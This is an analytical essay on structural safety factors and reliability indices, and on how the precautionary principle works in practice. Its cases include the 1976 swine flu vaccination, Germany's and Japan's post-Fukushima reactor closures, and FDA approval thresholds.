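Zipay and colleagues give a much shorter list for aircraft. They say the factor of 1.5 covers loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. In their view, it does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variation in material or manufacturing errors. Aerospace engineers have other safeguards for those, such as quality assurance and material strengths based on statistical tests.

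The disagreement is partly about how to label spare strength, which helps whatever the cause of the problem. But it can't cover every problem at once. A part with a factor of 1.5 survives a load 20% above the limit even if its material is 15% weaker than assumed, with about 6% to spare. If an error in the analysis means the part is another 10% weaker, it breaks. An engineer who relies on the factor to cover careless analysis therefore leaves less spare strength for storms.

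Aircraft sometimes need their safety margin in storms and other emergencies. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up over Japan in a gust well beyond its design limit. In 1985 a Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes and underwent forces of up to five times gravity, but the captain regained control.

### The reliability index

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* makes the basic case against safety factors. Strength and load both vary, so their ratio varies too, and no single value of it has engineering significance. Suppose that a beam's average strength is 2.1 times its average load. If the standard deviation is 10% of the average for the load and 5% for the strength, the chance of failure is less than one in a trillion. If the figures are 30% and 20%, it is about 1 in 60. The paper therefore argues that engineers should replace the safety factor with the probability of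 failure.

Engineers often express that probability as a reliability index, β. If strength and load are independent and normally distributed:

**β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(σ²strength + σ²load)**

The reliability index is the number of standard deviations between the average beam and failure, so a higher index means a safer beam. The Eurocodes, Europe's common standards for structural design, set a target of 3.8 over 50 years. Vrouwenvelder (2014) explains in *Reliability based structural design* that the target rises to 4.3 where a failure would have serious consequences and drops to 3.3 where they would be minor.

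Suppose the largest load on a beam in 50 years has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the beam's strength has a mean of R and a standard deviation of 0.1R. For a reliability index of 3.8, R must satisfy R − 100 = 3.8 × √(400 + 0.01R²), which gives a mean strength of about 210.

| Target index | Mean strength needed | Calculated chance of failure in 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.3 | 191 | 1 in 2,100 |
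| 3.8 | 210 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 4.3 | 232 | 1 in 117,000 |

Going from 3.8 to 4.3 takes about 10% more strength and cuts the calculated chance of failure more than eightfold.

Most practising engineers never calculate an index. They use partial factors, which divide the strength and multiply the loads. Code writers choose these factors so that typical designs come close to the target. At an index of 3.8, the beam's most likely failure occurs when its strength and load are both about 152. Codes usually define a material's strength as the level that 95% of samples exceed, which is 176 here, so the partial factor on strength is 176/152, or about 1.15. The factor on the load, measured from the average load, is 152/100, or 1.52.

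Real safety factors are similar. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists a factor of 1.15 for reinforcing steel and 1.5 for wind, snow and the weight of people and furniture in a building. However, the Eurocodes apply the 1.5 to an unusually high load rather than the average one.

Partial factors let a code treat each source of variation separately. If better quality control halved the variation in the beam's strength to 5%, a mean strength of 184, about 13% lower, would give the same index. *Quality Control and Structural Reliability* (2025) proposes a method for giving producers with better controls a smaller factor.

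Codes also take into account that some loads are unlikely to peak together. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, gives the example of a column that supports six floors, each of which carries its maximum load 1% of the time. If the floors are independent, the chance that all six reach their maximum together at any time in 50 years is about one in a million. Designing the column for the maximum load on every floor at once would therefore mostly protect against a very unlikely coincidence.

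### How code writers choose the target

In principle, the target should come from the cost of failure. Vrouwenvelder gives the basic calculation, in which the designer minimizes:

**building cost + probability of failure × cost of failure**

Suppose that making a building 10% stronger adds 1% to its cost. Under the assumptions of the beam example, raising the index from 3.3 to 3.8 is worthwhile if a collapse would cost more than about 24 times as much as the building. Raising it further to 4.3 is worthwhile if a collapse would cost more than about 157 times as much. For a $10 million building, a collapse would reach that second threshold if it killed about 110 people, at the US Department of Transportation's value per life.

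The Netherlands used this approach for its sea defences after the flood of 1953. According to the Dutch research agency PBL, the Delta Commission calculated that the water would have reached 5 metres above the Dutch standard sea level, instead of 3.85 metres, if every contributing factor had been at its worst that night. Records suggested a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a level in any given year. The commission also compared the cost of stronger defences with the losses from a flood, including deaths, to find the best level of protection.

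The Eurocode targets are less clearly connected to costs. Vrouwenvelder points out that they don't depend on how much extra strength costs, although in theory they should. The code also doesn't state whether the target is meant to protect lives or money, or how to treat buildings designed to last much longer or shorter than 50 years. Vrouwenvelder concludes that choosing the target is "still an unsolved problem" for code writers.

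Code writers can avoid estimating the cost of failure by matching the reliability of older designs. Thoft-Christensen describes the usual method: calculate the failure probabilities of parts designed under existing codes, then average them, giving more weight to the most common parts. The average becomes the new target, provided that even the least reliable part has performed well in service. Because the method averages probabilities, the less reliable parts affect the target most. If half the parts have a reliability index of 3 and half have an index of 5, the target index is about 3.2, which is lower than the average of the two indices, 4.

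This method carries the old margin, and the penalty weight it implied, into the new code. In the building example, a committee that keeps a target of 3.8 is acting as if a collapse costs between 24 and 157 times as much as the building, even if nobody on it has considered the question. A good service record shows that the old designs were strong enough, but not whether they were much stronger than necessary. Many structures have never carried more than a fraction of their design load, and engineers rarely investigate beams that haven't broken. This may be why some of the factors came down only in response to war or foreign competition.

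Matching the average also leaves large differences between individual designs. Köhler and colleagues calculated the reliability index for 810 combinations of materials and loads under the forthcoming second generation of Eurocodes. The code offers three alternative formulas for combining loads, and their average indices were 3.74, 3.51 and 3.48, all below the target of 3.8. Under the first formula, individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or failure probabilities from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 290,000.

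Much of this spread arises because a single factor of 1.5 covers wind, snow and furniture, though some of these loads are much harder to predict than others. Using separate factors, including 2.35 for snow, and lowering the factor for permanent loads from 1.35 to 1.19 cut the spread by about half. Köhler and colleagues say such a change could keep average safety at its present level, so builders could use materials more efficiently without anyone deciding what a collapse costs.

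Countries have used versions of all three formulas for about 20 years, and Köhler and colleagues know of no evidence that any of them has led to more failures. The calculated probabilities aren't forecasts, which helps explain this. Thoft-Christensen calls target probabilities of this kind "notional" and says nobody should read them as the share of structures that will fail.

### Hidden safety

Structures are often stronger than calculated because the standard formulas are conservative. Engineers call this extra strength hidden safety, since it doesn't appear in any safety factor. In the data that Köhler and colleagues use, steel beams are on average 15% stronger in bending than the standard formula predicts, and snow loads are on average 19% lower than predicted. A steel roof under snow may therefore have about 40% more reserve strength than its stated safety factors imply.

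Hidden safety can disappear when engineers improve their models. Suppose a cautious formula made the beam with a mean strength of 210 about 15% stronger than the code required. An engineer with an accurate formula could satisfy the same code with a mean strength of 183, and the calculated chance of failure would be about 15 times higher. A better model also reduces uncertainty, which lowers the chance of failure. Teichgräber therefore proposes adjusting the partial factors when engineers adopt more advanced models.

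Hidden safety also makes the historical record harder to interpret. A century in which aircraft or boilers rarely failed is evidence that the safety factor was enough when combined with the materials, inspections and crude formulas of the time. It doesn't show that the same factor would be enough with accurate formulas.

### Whether probabilities can replace safety factors

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that engineers need both. They consider probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of a safety measure, but in most applications there is too much uncertainty for it to produce an objective probability of failure. Safety factors are therefore indispensable for dangers that have no meaningful probability.

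Hansson explains in an earlier paper that engineers can in principle assign probabilities to variation in loads and materials, but they have the least data on the extreme values that cause failures. Two standard curves, the gamma and the lognormal, may fit the same measurements equally well. In the beam example, the chance of a load above 140 would be 3.2% with a gamma curve and 3.6% with a lognormal curve. The chance of a load above 200 would be 0.0034% with the gamma curve and almost five times as high, 0.016%, with the lognormal.

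Mistakes in the theory or the calculation are harder still to include, because a calculation can't accurately correct for the possibility that it is wrong. Hansson imagines a ship that a convincing analysis shows to be almost unsinkable, so that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. Hansson argues that a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway.

A break-even calculation supports this conclusion. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, the lifeboats are worth their cost when the true chance of sinking is about 70 times the calculated chance. If the calculated chance is one in a million, a 1 in 14,000 chance that the analysis has missed something that will sink the ship is enough to justify them. Few engineers should be confident that the chance of such an omission is lower than that for a new design.

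However, this calculation treats doubt about the analysis as a probability, and many reliability engineers would answer Doorn and Hansson in the same way. Vrouwenvelder says the field generally uses Bayesian probabilities, which express a degree of belief. This lets engineers combine natural variation with their own ignorance in one calculation, and update the result when new evidence arrives. The dispute is mainly about whether a number based largely on judgement is meaningful enough to design with.

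Choosing a safety factor also requires judgement. The possibility of unknown errors is a good reason to have some margin, but it doesn't settle whether an engineer should use 1.5 or 3. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) proposed a compromise that combines an allowable risk with an "uncertainty factor" for incomplete knowledge. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, regard safety factors as methods for making decisions from incomplete data, not as standards of what is right. On that view, an engineer can use 1.5 without believing it is the correct number.

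### Errors that safety factors don't cover

Neither approach deals well with gross errors, such as using the wrong grade of steel, misreading a drawing or overlooking a way the structure can fail. Thoft-Christensen writes that such errors cause the vast majority of structural failures. In one study of 120 building failures, more than 60% were due to a lack of experience. In about half of the 120, the main cause was a failure to understand the relevant design concepts.

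In an example from Thoft-Christensen, a steel structure has a reliability index of 3.02 and a 0.13% chance of failure. If the builders mistakenly use a weaker grade of steel, the index falls to 1.00 and the chance of failure rises to 16%. If this happened in 1 structure in 100, the mistake would cause more than half of all failures.

In this example, a larger safety factor would still help. Using 10% more steel everywhere cuts the chance of failure about elevenfold for structures built with the correct steel, but only from 16% to 6% for those built with the wrong steel. Total failures fall to about a quarter of what they were, and the wrong steel causes about 85% of those that remain. Each further addition of steel therefore prevents fewer failures, and checking which steel has arrived starts to look like the better investment.

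According to Thoft-Christensen, analyses of past failures show that slightly larger safety factors would not have prevented most of them. That probably understates how much safety factors help, because such analyses include only the structures that failed. If a builder uses the wrong steel but the spare strength holds the building up, nobody may ever notice. Even so, the evidence supports Thoft-Christensen's view that engineers should put relatively more resources into inspection and checking.

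Zipay and colleagues describe how a large safety factor can discourage testing. Several space projects had used a factor of 2.0 for particular parts that engineers had not tested. The practice spread, and designers came to treat 2.0 as a general rule that excused them from testing. Zipay and colleagues call this unacceptable because a high factor can't make up for misunderstanding how loads travel through a structure.

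### Why extra strength is usually the cheaper mistake

Engineering has several advantages that other fields lack, and the most important is that a little extra strength buys a lot of safety. Zipay and colleagues estimate how much structural weight an aircraft would save with a lower factor. They also offer a simple way to calculate the risk, which assumes that loads follow a normal distribution and that strength doesn't vary. For a limit load of three standard deviations, it gives these results:

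| Safety factor | Structural weight saved | Chance that a load exceeds the strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | None | 3 in a million |
| 1.4 | 4% | 13 in a million |
| 1.25 | 10.5% | 88 in a million |

Under these conditions, overestimating the cost of failure does little harm. Suppose that 10% more strength adds 1% to the cost of the building, as before, and that a collapse would cost 100 times as much as the building. A designer who believes it would cost 1,000 times as much chooses an index of 4.3 instead of 3.8 and wastes about 0.4% of the building's cost. If the designer believes the figure is 100 when it is really 1,000, the expected loss is about 5.4% of the building's cost, or 15 times as much.

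The extra material used for caution still adds up. Teichgräber notes that construction in the European Union uses about 3 tonnes of material per person each year. Extra weight is far more expensive in spacecraft. Zipay and colleagues report that the Space Shuttle program budgeted $50,000 for each pound its engineers removed from the design, and they advise against adding arbitrary "uncertainty factors" at the start.

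Engineers also learn from failures, because a collapse is hard to miss and people usually investigate it. Early designers didn't know about metal fatigue or how some kinds of concrete deteriorate. Thoft-Christensen expects more such surprises, and expects researchers to study each one and add it to the profession's knowledge. In Britain in the early 1970s, structural failures killed an average of 14 people a year, about half of them during construction.

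Most loads don't change in response to the design. For example, snow is no heavier on a strong roof than on a weak one. People, however, can respond to added safety. Hansson cites evidence that some drivers with better brakes drove faster or braked later, which used up part of the added safety. Vrouwenvelder excludes vandalism and terrorism because they are extremely difficult to model, since the attacker generally tries to produce a load greater than the strength. Attackers similarly try to defeat a language model's safeguards, so the good record of safety factors against wind and snow is a poor guide to how well a margin will work there.

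## The precautionary principle in argument and in practice

Caution is often more expensive for regulators of chemicals, drugs and power stations than for structural engineers. A ban can be expensive, and the harm it is meant to prevent may take decades to appear. The best-known rule for such cases is the precautionary principle, which grew out of German environmental law in the 1970s. Its supporters and critics often have different versions of it in mind.

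### Weak and strong versions

Governments adopted the most widely accepted version of the precautionary principle at the United Nations' Earth Summit in 1992, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. Under this principle, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. This version is weak because it rules out one argument for inaction without requiring any particular action. A regulator who waits for proof of harm is in effect using a probability threshold of 100%, which is right only if the harm counts for nothing. But a regulator who rejects that threshold still needs a probability of harm and a penalty weight to choose a better one.

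Strong versions of the precautionary principle place the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote that the proponent, not the public, should bear this burden. A paper from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, lists shifting the burden to proponents as one of four usual components of the principle. The others are preventive action under uncertainty, a search for alternatives and public participation in decisions. In the strongest form, regulators would forbid an activity that might cause serious damage until scientists show that the damage will not occur.

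How strict the precautionary principle is depends on the standard of proof. To show with 95% confidence that a product harms fewer than 1 user in 1,000, its maker needs about 3,000 users with no cases of harm. For 1 in a million, the maker needs about 3 million. No number of harmless cases can show that the risk is zero, so a regulator who demanded proof of zero risk would ban everything with a plausible risk, as if the penalty weight were infinite.

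### The objection that the principle forbids everything

The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids any action that carries a plausible risk of serious harm. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that this version gives no guidance, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Keeping a drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. Closing a nuclear power station removes the risk of a meltdown but may lead to more coal burning, so a regulator following the principle could neither close the station nor keep it open.

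Suppose that approving a vaccine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing 100,000 deaths, and that withholding it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the same number. The strong version of the precautionary principle forbids both choices. Expected deaths are 10 for approval and 100 for withholding, so a regulator who compares the two can easily choose approval.

Sunstein also explained why people often think the principle gives clear advice. They tend to notice only some of the risks, because losses trouble them more than missed gains, they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, and many assume that natural things are safe. They then apply the principle to those risks and overlook the ones their precaution creates.

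The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting where the principle applies. Gardiner defended the worst-case rule, which philosophers call maximin, under conditions adapted from John Rawls:

- the decision makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care little about what they could gain beyond the worst result of the cautious option;
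- the other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.

Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, so that nobody can block a project with a far-fetched story. When all these conditions hold, the principle doesn't forbid everything, because even the worst result of the cautious option is tolerable. But they rarely all hold. A country considering closing its reactors might meet the second condition if it has plenty of spare wind power, but not if it would burn coal instead, because the extra pollution would kill people. Applying the second condition also requires some judgement of what would be lost by being cautious, which is part of the comparison the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

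In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel kept the principle's scope wider but restricted which precautions it can recommend. Each version of the principle has three parts: how much evidence of a threat it requires, how serious the harm must be, and what to do about it. Steel required the precaution to be proportional to the threat. This includes consistency, which means that a version recommending a precaution must not also recommend against it because of the precaution's own risks. Among the precautions that pass this test, regulators should prefer the less costly.

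The test helps with Sunstein's nuclear example. The rule "ban any activity that could plausibly kill 1,000 people" bans running reactors, since an accident could kill that many. But if coal plants would replace the reactors and their pollution would also kill 1,000 people, the same rule bans closing the reactors. The closure therefore fails the test if coal replaces them, but may pass if wind does. Someone who wants to close the reactors anyway could limit the rule to single events that kill 1,000 people, which would exclude the slow effects of pollution. So the result still depends on how the regulator defines serious harm.

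A 2000 communication from the European Commission turned the principle into administrative guidance. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) quotes its definition, under which institutions "may take protective measures" before the seriousness of a risk is fully apparent. This permits action but does not require it. The Commission added that measures should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with similar measures already taken. It also said that regulators should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and review their measures as the science develops.

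This largely answers Sunstein's objection, because regulators have to consider the risks on both sides. But the decision then depends mostly on how they compare the costs, and the Commission did not specify a penalty weight for that comparison. It treated the acceptable level of risk as a political decision.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Whether precaution often goes wrong is partly a question of fact. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes on hazards such as leaded petrol. For the first volume, published in 2001, the editors chose cases in which regulators had early warnings and failed to act. They also asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

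*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) reports a more systematic search for such examples. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 volume, describes the method. The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of books and articles, several of them by critics of environmental regulation.

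A case counted as a genuine false positive only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. The researchers relied first on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on national reviews, and on individual journal articles only when there was nothing else.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
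| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false positive | 4 | Swine flu vaccination in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that many of the critics' favorite examples are weak.

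The 88 cases are complaints about regulation, not a sample of regulations, so the true error rate of precautionary regulation could be higher or lower than four in 88. The false negatives in *Late lessons* don't give a rate either, because the editors selected them for being false negatives.

If we count only the 28 real risks and the 4 false alarms, one case in eight was a false alarm. This leaves out the uncertain cases. If half of those turn out to be harmless, the number of false alarms will rise from 4 to 20. Scientists rarely reach high confidence that something is safe. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

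In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt to measure such errors but objected that a risk can count as "real" under the criteria when nobody has demonstrated any harm. For example, the researchers treated regulators' deliberately high estimates of a risk as the true values, and took assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the dioxin risks were real. The category does look broad, since it includes global warming and lung cancer from second-hand smoke but also monosodium glutamate, a flavoring that US regulators regard as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that the verdicts involve judgement, and published the full list so that others could repeat the exercise.

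Even if every verdict were correct, the review would test only whether a risk existed, not whether the precaution was worth its cost. A rule that cost $10 billion and prevented one death would count as a correct response to a real risk. A precaution against a risk that turned out not to exist may still have been a good decision at the time.

The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme in the United States is an example. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza that resembled the one behind the 1918–1919 pandemic, and one of them died. Every new strain scientists had seen before had been followed by a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million vaccinations because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré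 syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths.

The programme, including lawsuits, cost about $220 million. The milder of the two previous pandemics, in 1968, had cost the country $3.9 billion. Ignoring inflation, vaccination was worth the money if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about 6%, or 12% if the vaccine would have prevented only half the losses. The officials could reasonably have thought the chance was higher. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was an overreaction, given what scientists knew.

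A cheaper precaution may have been available. One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, which would have kept open the option of vaccinating people later. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. The main argument against it was that distribution would take too long. In 1957, doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before the large outbreaks began.

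The other three false alarms did less visible damage. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided that farmers should plant more corn because it expected a plant disease to be as destructive as the year before. In 1977 regulators required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that apparently doesn't operate in humans. In 1968 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after studies found harm in animals, and it was slow to approve other uses of irradiation. The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe. One US government estimate put the savings from irradiating 10% of poultry at up to $50 million a year. People who caught food poisoning in the meantime couldn't know that irradiation might have prevented it.

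In *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, Shrader-Frechette distinguishes pure science from science that affects people's welfare. Guarding mainly against false positives makes sense in pure science, partly because nobody's welfare is at stake. Shrader-Frechette objects to carrying this habit over to public health, where missing a real hazard can kill people. This is a good argument against demanding proof of harm before acting, but a weaker one for accepting false alarms freely, because a false alarm can also kill people if the precaution is dangerous.

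### Closing reactors after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors that year and set a schedule for closing the rest. Japan had stopped all its reactors by May 2012. Economists later measured some of the costs of both decisions.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimate that the phase-out cost Germany €3–8 billion a year. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data from German power plants to predict each plant's output from demand, fuel prices and other conditions. They then compared the model's predictions with and without the closed reactors. The data covered 2010–2019, according to Deschenes (2022) in *Out of phase*.

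An earlier working paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), gives more detail, though its total cost of about $12 billion a year is higher than the published range. The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced a little over half of it, and most of the rest came from net imports, gas and lignite (a soft, dirty form of coal). The extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year, which made up over 70% of the cost. The rest was mainly climate damage and more expensive fuel.

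The number of deaths is uncertain. Jarvis and colleagues valued the deaths at $8.7 billion a year using reported emissions from power stations, and at $4.3 billion using measurements from nearby air pollution monitors. They preferred the higher figure because its method covers more pollutants and better models how pollution spreads. Even the lower figure is far larger than the estimated benefit of closing the reactors, which was about $0.2 billion a year at typical published values for the risks of accidents and nuclear waste.

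The working paper also includes a break-even calculation. Without the new policy, the reactors would have closed about ten years later, so the cost adds up over 21 years to about $250 billion. The highest estimate of the cost of the Fukushima accident is about $750 billion. The closures would therefore be worthwhile only if an accident of that size had at least a 33% chance of happening without them. With the published annual cost range of €3–8 billion, at $1.13 to the euro, the break-even chance falls to 9–25%.

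The actual chance was probably much lower. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's reactors have a 50% chance of another accident on Fukushima's scale every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of those reactors, so if its reactors were as dangerous as average, the chance of such an accident there over 21 years was about 0.4% to 1%. To justify the closures, an accident would have had to cost $7 trillion to $49 trillion, or 10 to 65 times the highest estimate for Fukushima.

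Supporters of the phase-out can answer that an accident near a large German city could be much worse than Fukushima, where the wind blew most of the fallout over the sea. Lemke (2023), then Germany's environment minister, argued that a nuclear accident could cause more devastation than any other energy source could, and that no insurance policy covers it. Possible causes included terrorism, plane crashes and military attacks like those Russia had carried out in Ukraine. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* also points out that the estimated benefit depends on the accident probabilities used.

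These are reasons to raise the estimate of the benefit, but they would have to raise it at least tenfold. That is possible if the worst accidents are bad enough, as with Weitzman's fat tails. But someone who defends the closures on those grounds should estimate how bad such an accident would be and how likely it is. Lemke's argument that nuclear power can never be absolutely safe, which is also true of coal, includes neither estimate.

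Japan replaced its nuclear power mainly with imported fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. Before the accident, nuclear power supplied 44% of electricity in some regions and none in Okinawa, so prices rose by different amounts. By the end of 2014 they were 38% higher in the Tokyo region than in January 2011, but about 15% higher in the Chugoku region, which had used little nuclear power.

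Neidell and colleagues used these differences to estimate the effect on deaths, with monthly data from 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. A 10% rise in price reduced household electricity use by about 3%, after a delay of two months. Most Japanese homes use electricity for heating, and people who heat their homes less are more vulnerable to cold. Each additional hour below freezing raised the monthly death rate by about 0.03% compared with a mild hour, and a 10% higher price added about 0.01 percentage points to this. They found no such effect in warmer weather, as we'd expect if the deaths came from reduced heating.

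They attribute 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities to higher prices between 2011 and 2014. The cities have 28% of Japan's population, so scaling up gives more than 4,500 deaths nationwide. By comparison, researchers project about 130 deaths from the accident's radiation, and the evacuation had led to an estimated 1,232 deaths by March 2015.

An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. That conclusion depends on the nationwide figure, since the unscaled figure of 1,280 is slightly below the combined total of 1,362 for radiation and evacuation. Scaling up assumes that people elsewhere had similar weather and responded to prices in the same way. On the other hand, the study leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution. Most of the deaths attributed to the accident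 came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution.

The deaths caused by the shutdown are also better compared with those it could have prevented in future accidents than with those at Fukushima, which had already happened. If each future accident had killed as many people as Fukushima, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three in four years to save as many lives as were lost because of it. An accident can do great damage without killing anyone, for example by making towns uninhabitable, so deaths alone don't determine whether the shutdown was justified. But they make it hard to defend the shutdown as a way to protect life.

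The government could have prevented some of these deaths without restarting a reactor, for instance by subsidizing winter heating. The harm a precaution causes therefore depends partly on what a government does about the side effects.

### One approval threshold for every disease

In almost every decision, drug regulators risk either approving a drug that doesn't work or rejecting one that does. By convention, a drug passes its trial only if a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5% chance of doing at least as well. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked whether 2.5% is the right threshold.

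"Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" uses data on death and disability in the United States to estimate the relative harm of approving an ineffective drug and rejecting an effective one. It then calculates the approval threshold with the lowest expected harm for each of 25 of the most lethal diseases. In the original version (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), the best threshold was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and was treated as having no existing therapy, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. The conventional 2.5% threshold was therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and about twice as lenient as it should have been for prostate cancer.

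A simplified example shows how much these thresholds matter. Suppose that half of all candidate drugs work, and that each trial is large enough to give a working drug an 80% chance of passing at the usual 2.5% threshold. The last column shows how many times worse approving a useless drug must be than rejecting a good one for each threshold to be the best choice.

| Threshold | Useless drugs approved, per 1,000 | Working drugs rejected, per 1,000 | Implied weight on approving a useless drug |
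| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2% | 12 | 293 | 11 |
| 2.5% | 25 | 200 | 4.8 |
| 27.9% | 279 | 13 | 0.1 |

At 27.9%, a regulator acts as if rejecting a good drug is ten times as bad as approving a useless one. That is plausible for patients who will soon die without treatment. For a disease people can live with for years, the side effects of a useless drug matter more, and so does the chance that patients will take it instead of something better.

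These thresholds are only as reliable as the cost estimates behind them. Data on death and disability measure a disease's severity, but not how patients would weigh a small chance of a cure against months of side effects. A lower standard might also weaken companies' incentive to run good trials. Still, ordinary errors in the cost estimates can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 1.2% and 27.9%. The most useful finding is that a single level of caution can be too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others, which people would miss if they debated only whether the FDA is too strict overall.

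### Victims nobody can count

When a regulator approves a dangerous drug, doctors can often identify the patients it harmed. When a regulator delays a good drug, some patients die of the disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. The same is true of the German reactors. Deschenes points out that a nuclear accident is highly visible, while deaths from air pollution are difficult to attribute to a particular power station. About 900,000 people die in Germany each year, so the estimated 1,100 extra deaths are about 1 in 800. An ordinary flu season can change the total by far more. In 2015, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out.

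This visibility bias can distort the penalty weight even if a regulator is trying to be fair. Suppose the true weight is 9, so the best threshold is 10%. If the regulator hears about every death from an approved product but only one in ten of the deaths from refusing or delaying one, the weight will appear to be 90, and the regulator will set the threshold at about 1%. Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because each visible disaster leads to calls for stricter rules, while no one campaigns for the victims of strict rules.

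Comparison with another country sometimes shows what a different decision would have led to. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies, mostly in countries that had approved it. Americans could see from those countries what harm the delay had prevented. Similarly, patients waiting for a drug to be approved can point to the lives it is already saving abroad. No such comparison is possible if every country makes the same decision.

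The bias doesn't always favor caution. Some hazards also produce victims whom nobody can identify, particularly if the harm takes decades to appear or only slightly raises the rate of a common disease. In that case the harm from a ban, such as a closed factory, is easier to see than the lives it saves. Hansen and Tickner argue that regulators are too reluctant to act, partly because affected industries may challenge them and because acknowledging a hazard creates pressure to do something about it. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which of the two errors produces victims who can be identified and can complain.

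Some false alarms may also have gone uncounted because they weren't visible. Hansen and colleagues could review only cases that someone had already complained about in print. If a needless precaution kept a useful product from ever reaching the market, there may have been nobody to complain.

### From single cases to a general rule

The studies of Germany and Japan are natural experiments, in which researchers use a sudden outside event to estimate what a policy did. They are good evidence that a precaution can kill many people without anyone noticing, which is enough to reject the common assumption that caution costs only money. The studies are much less informative about the benefit. If the chance of a major accident in Germany over 21 years was at most about 1%, there would probably have been no accident whether or not closing the reactors was wise. More data on German power stations cannot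 change that, so researchers have to estimate the benefit from a model of the risk.

Researchers also choose natural experiments because they are easy to study. Jarvis and colleagues list the size, speed and political cause of the German closures as advantages for their research. Those features may also have made the closures unusually expensive, since the country had little time to build alternatives to its existing coal plants. A slower phase-out might have cost less but would have been harder to measure. The working paper's estimate fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion a year under the assumption that the closures had encouraged more renewable energy, but in that scenario the added renewable energy replaced only a small part of the extra fossil fuel.

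Which substitutes are available probably matters more than the general attitude to risk. Hansen and Tickner note that restricting food irradiation did little harm to consumers because better hygiene could achieve much the same result. When German reactors closed, the main substitute was coal. Before deciding, a regulator can often find out what people will use instead, even without knowing the penalty weight.

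Supporters of the precautionary principle can fairly say that the nuclear closures are evidence against careless use of it. Steel's consistency test or the Commission's guidance would have required a government to examine the deaths from coal first. The strong version has no such defense, because it covers only the risks of the proposed activity. But the better versions avoid the mistake by requiring a comparison of harms on both sides, so much of their success would be due to that comparison rather than to the presumption in favor of caution.

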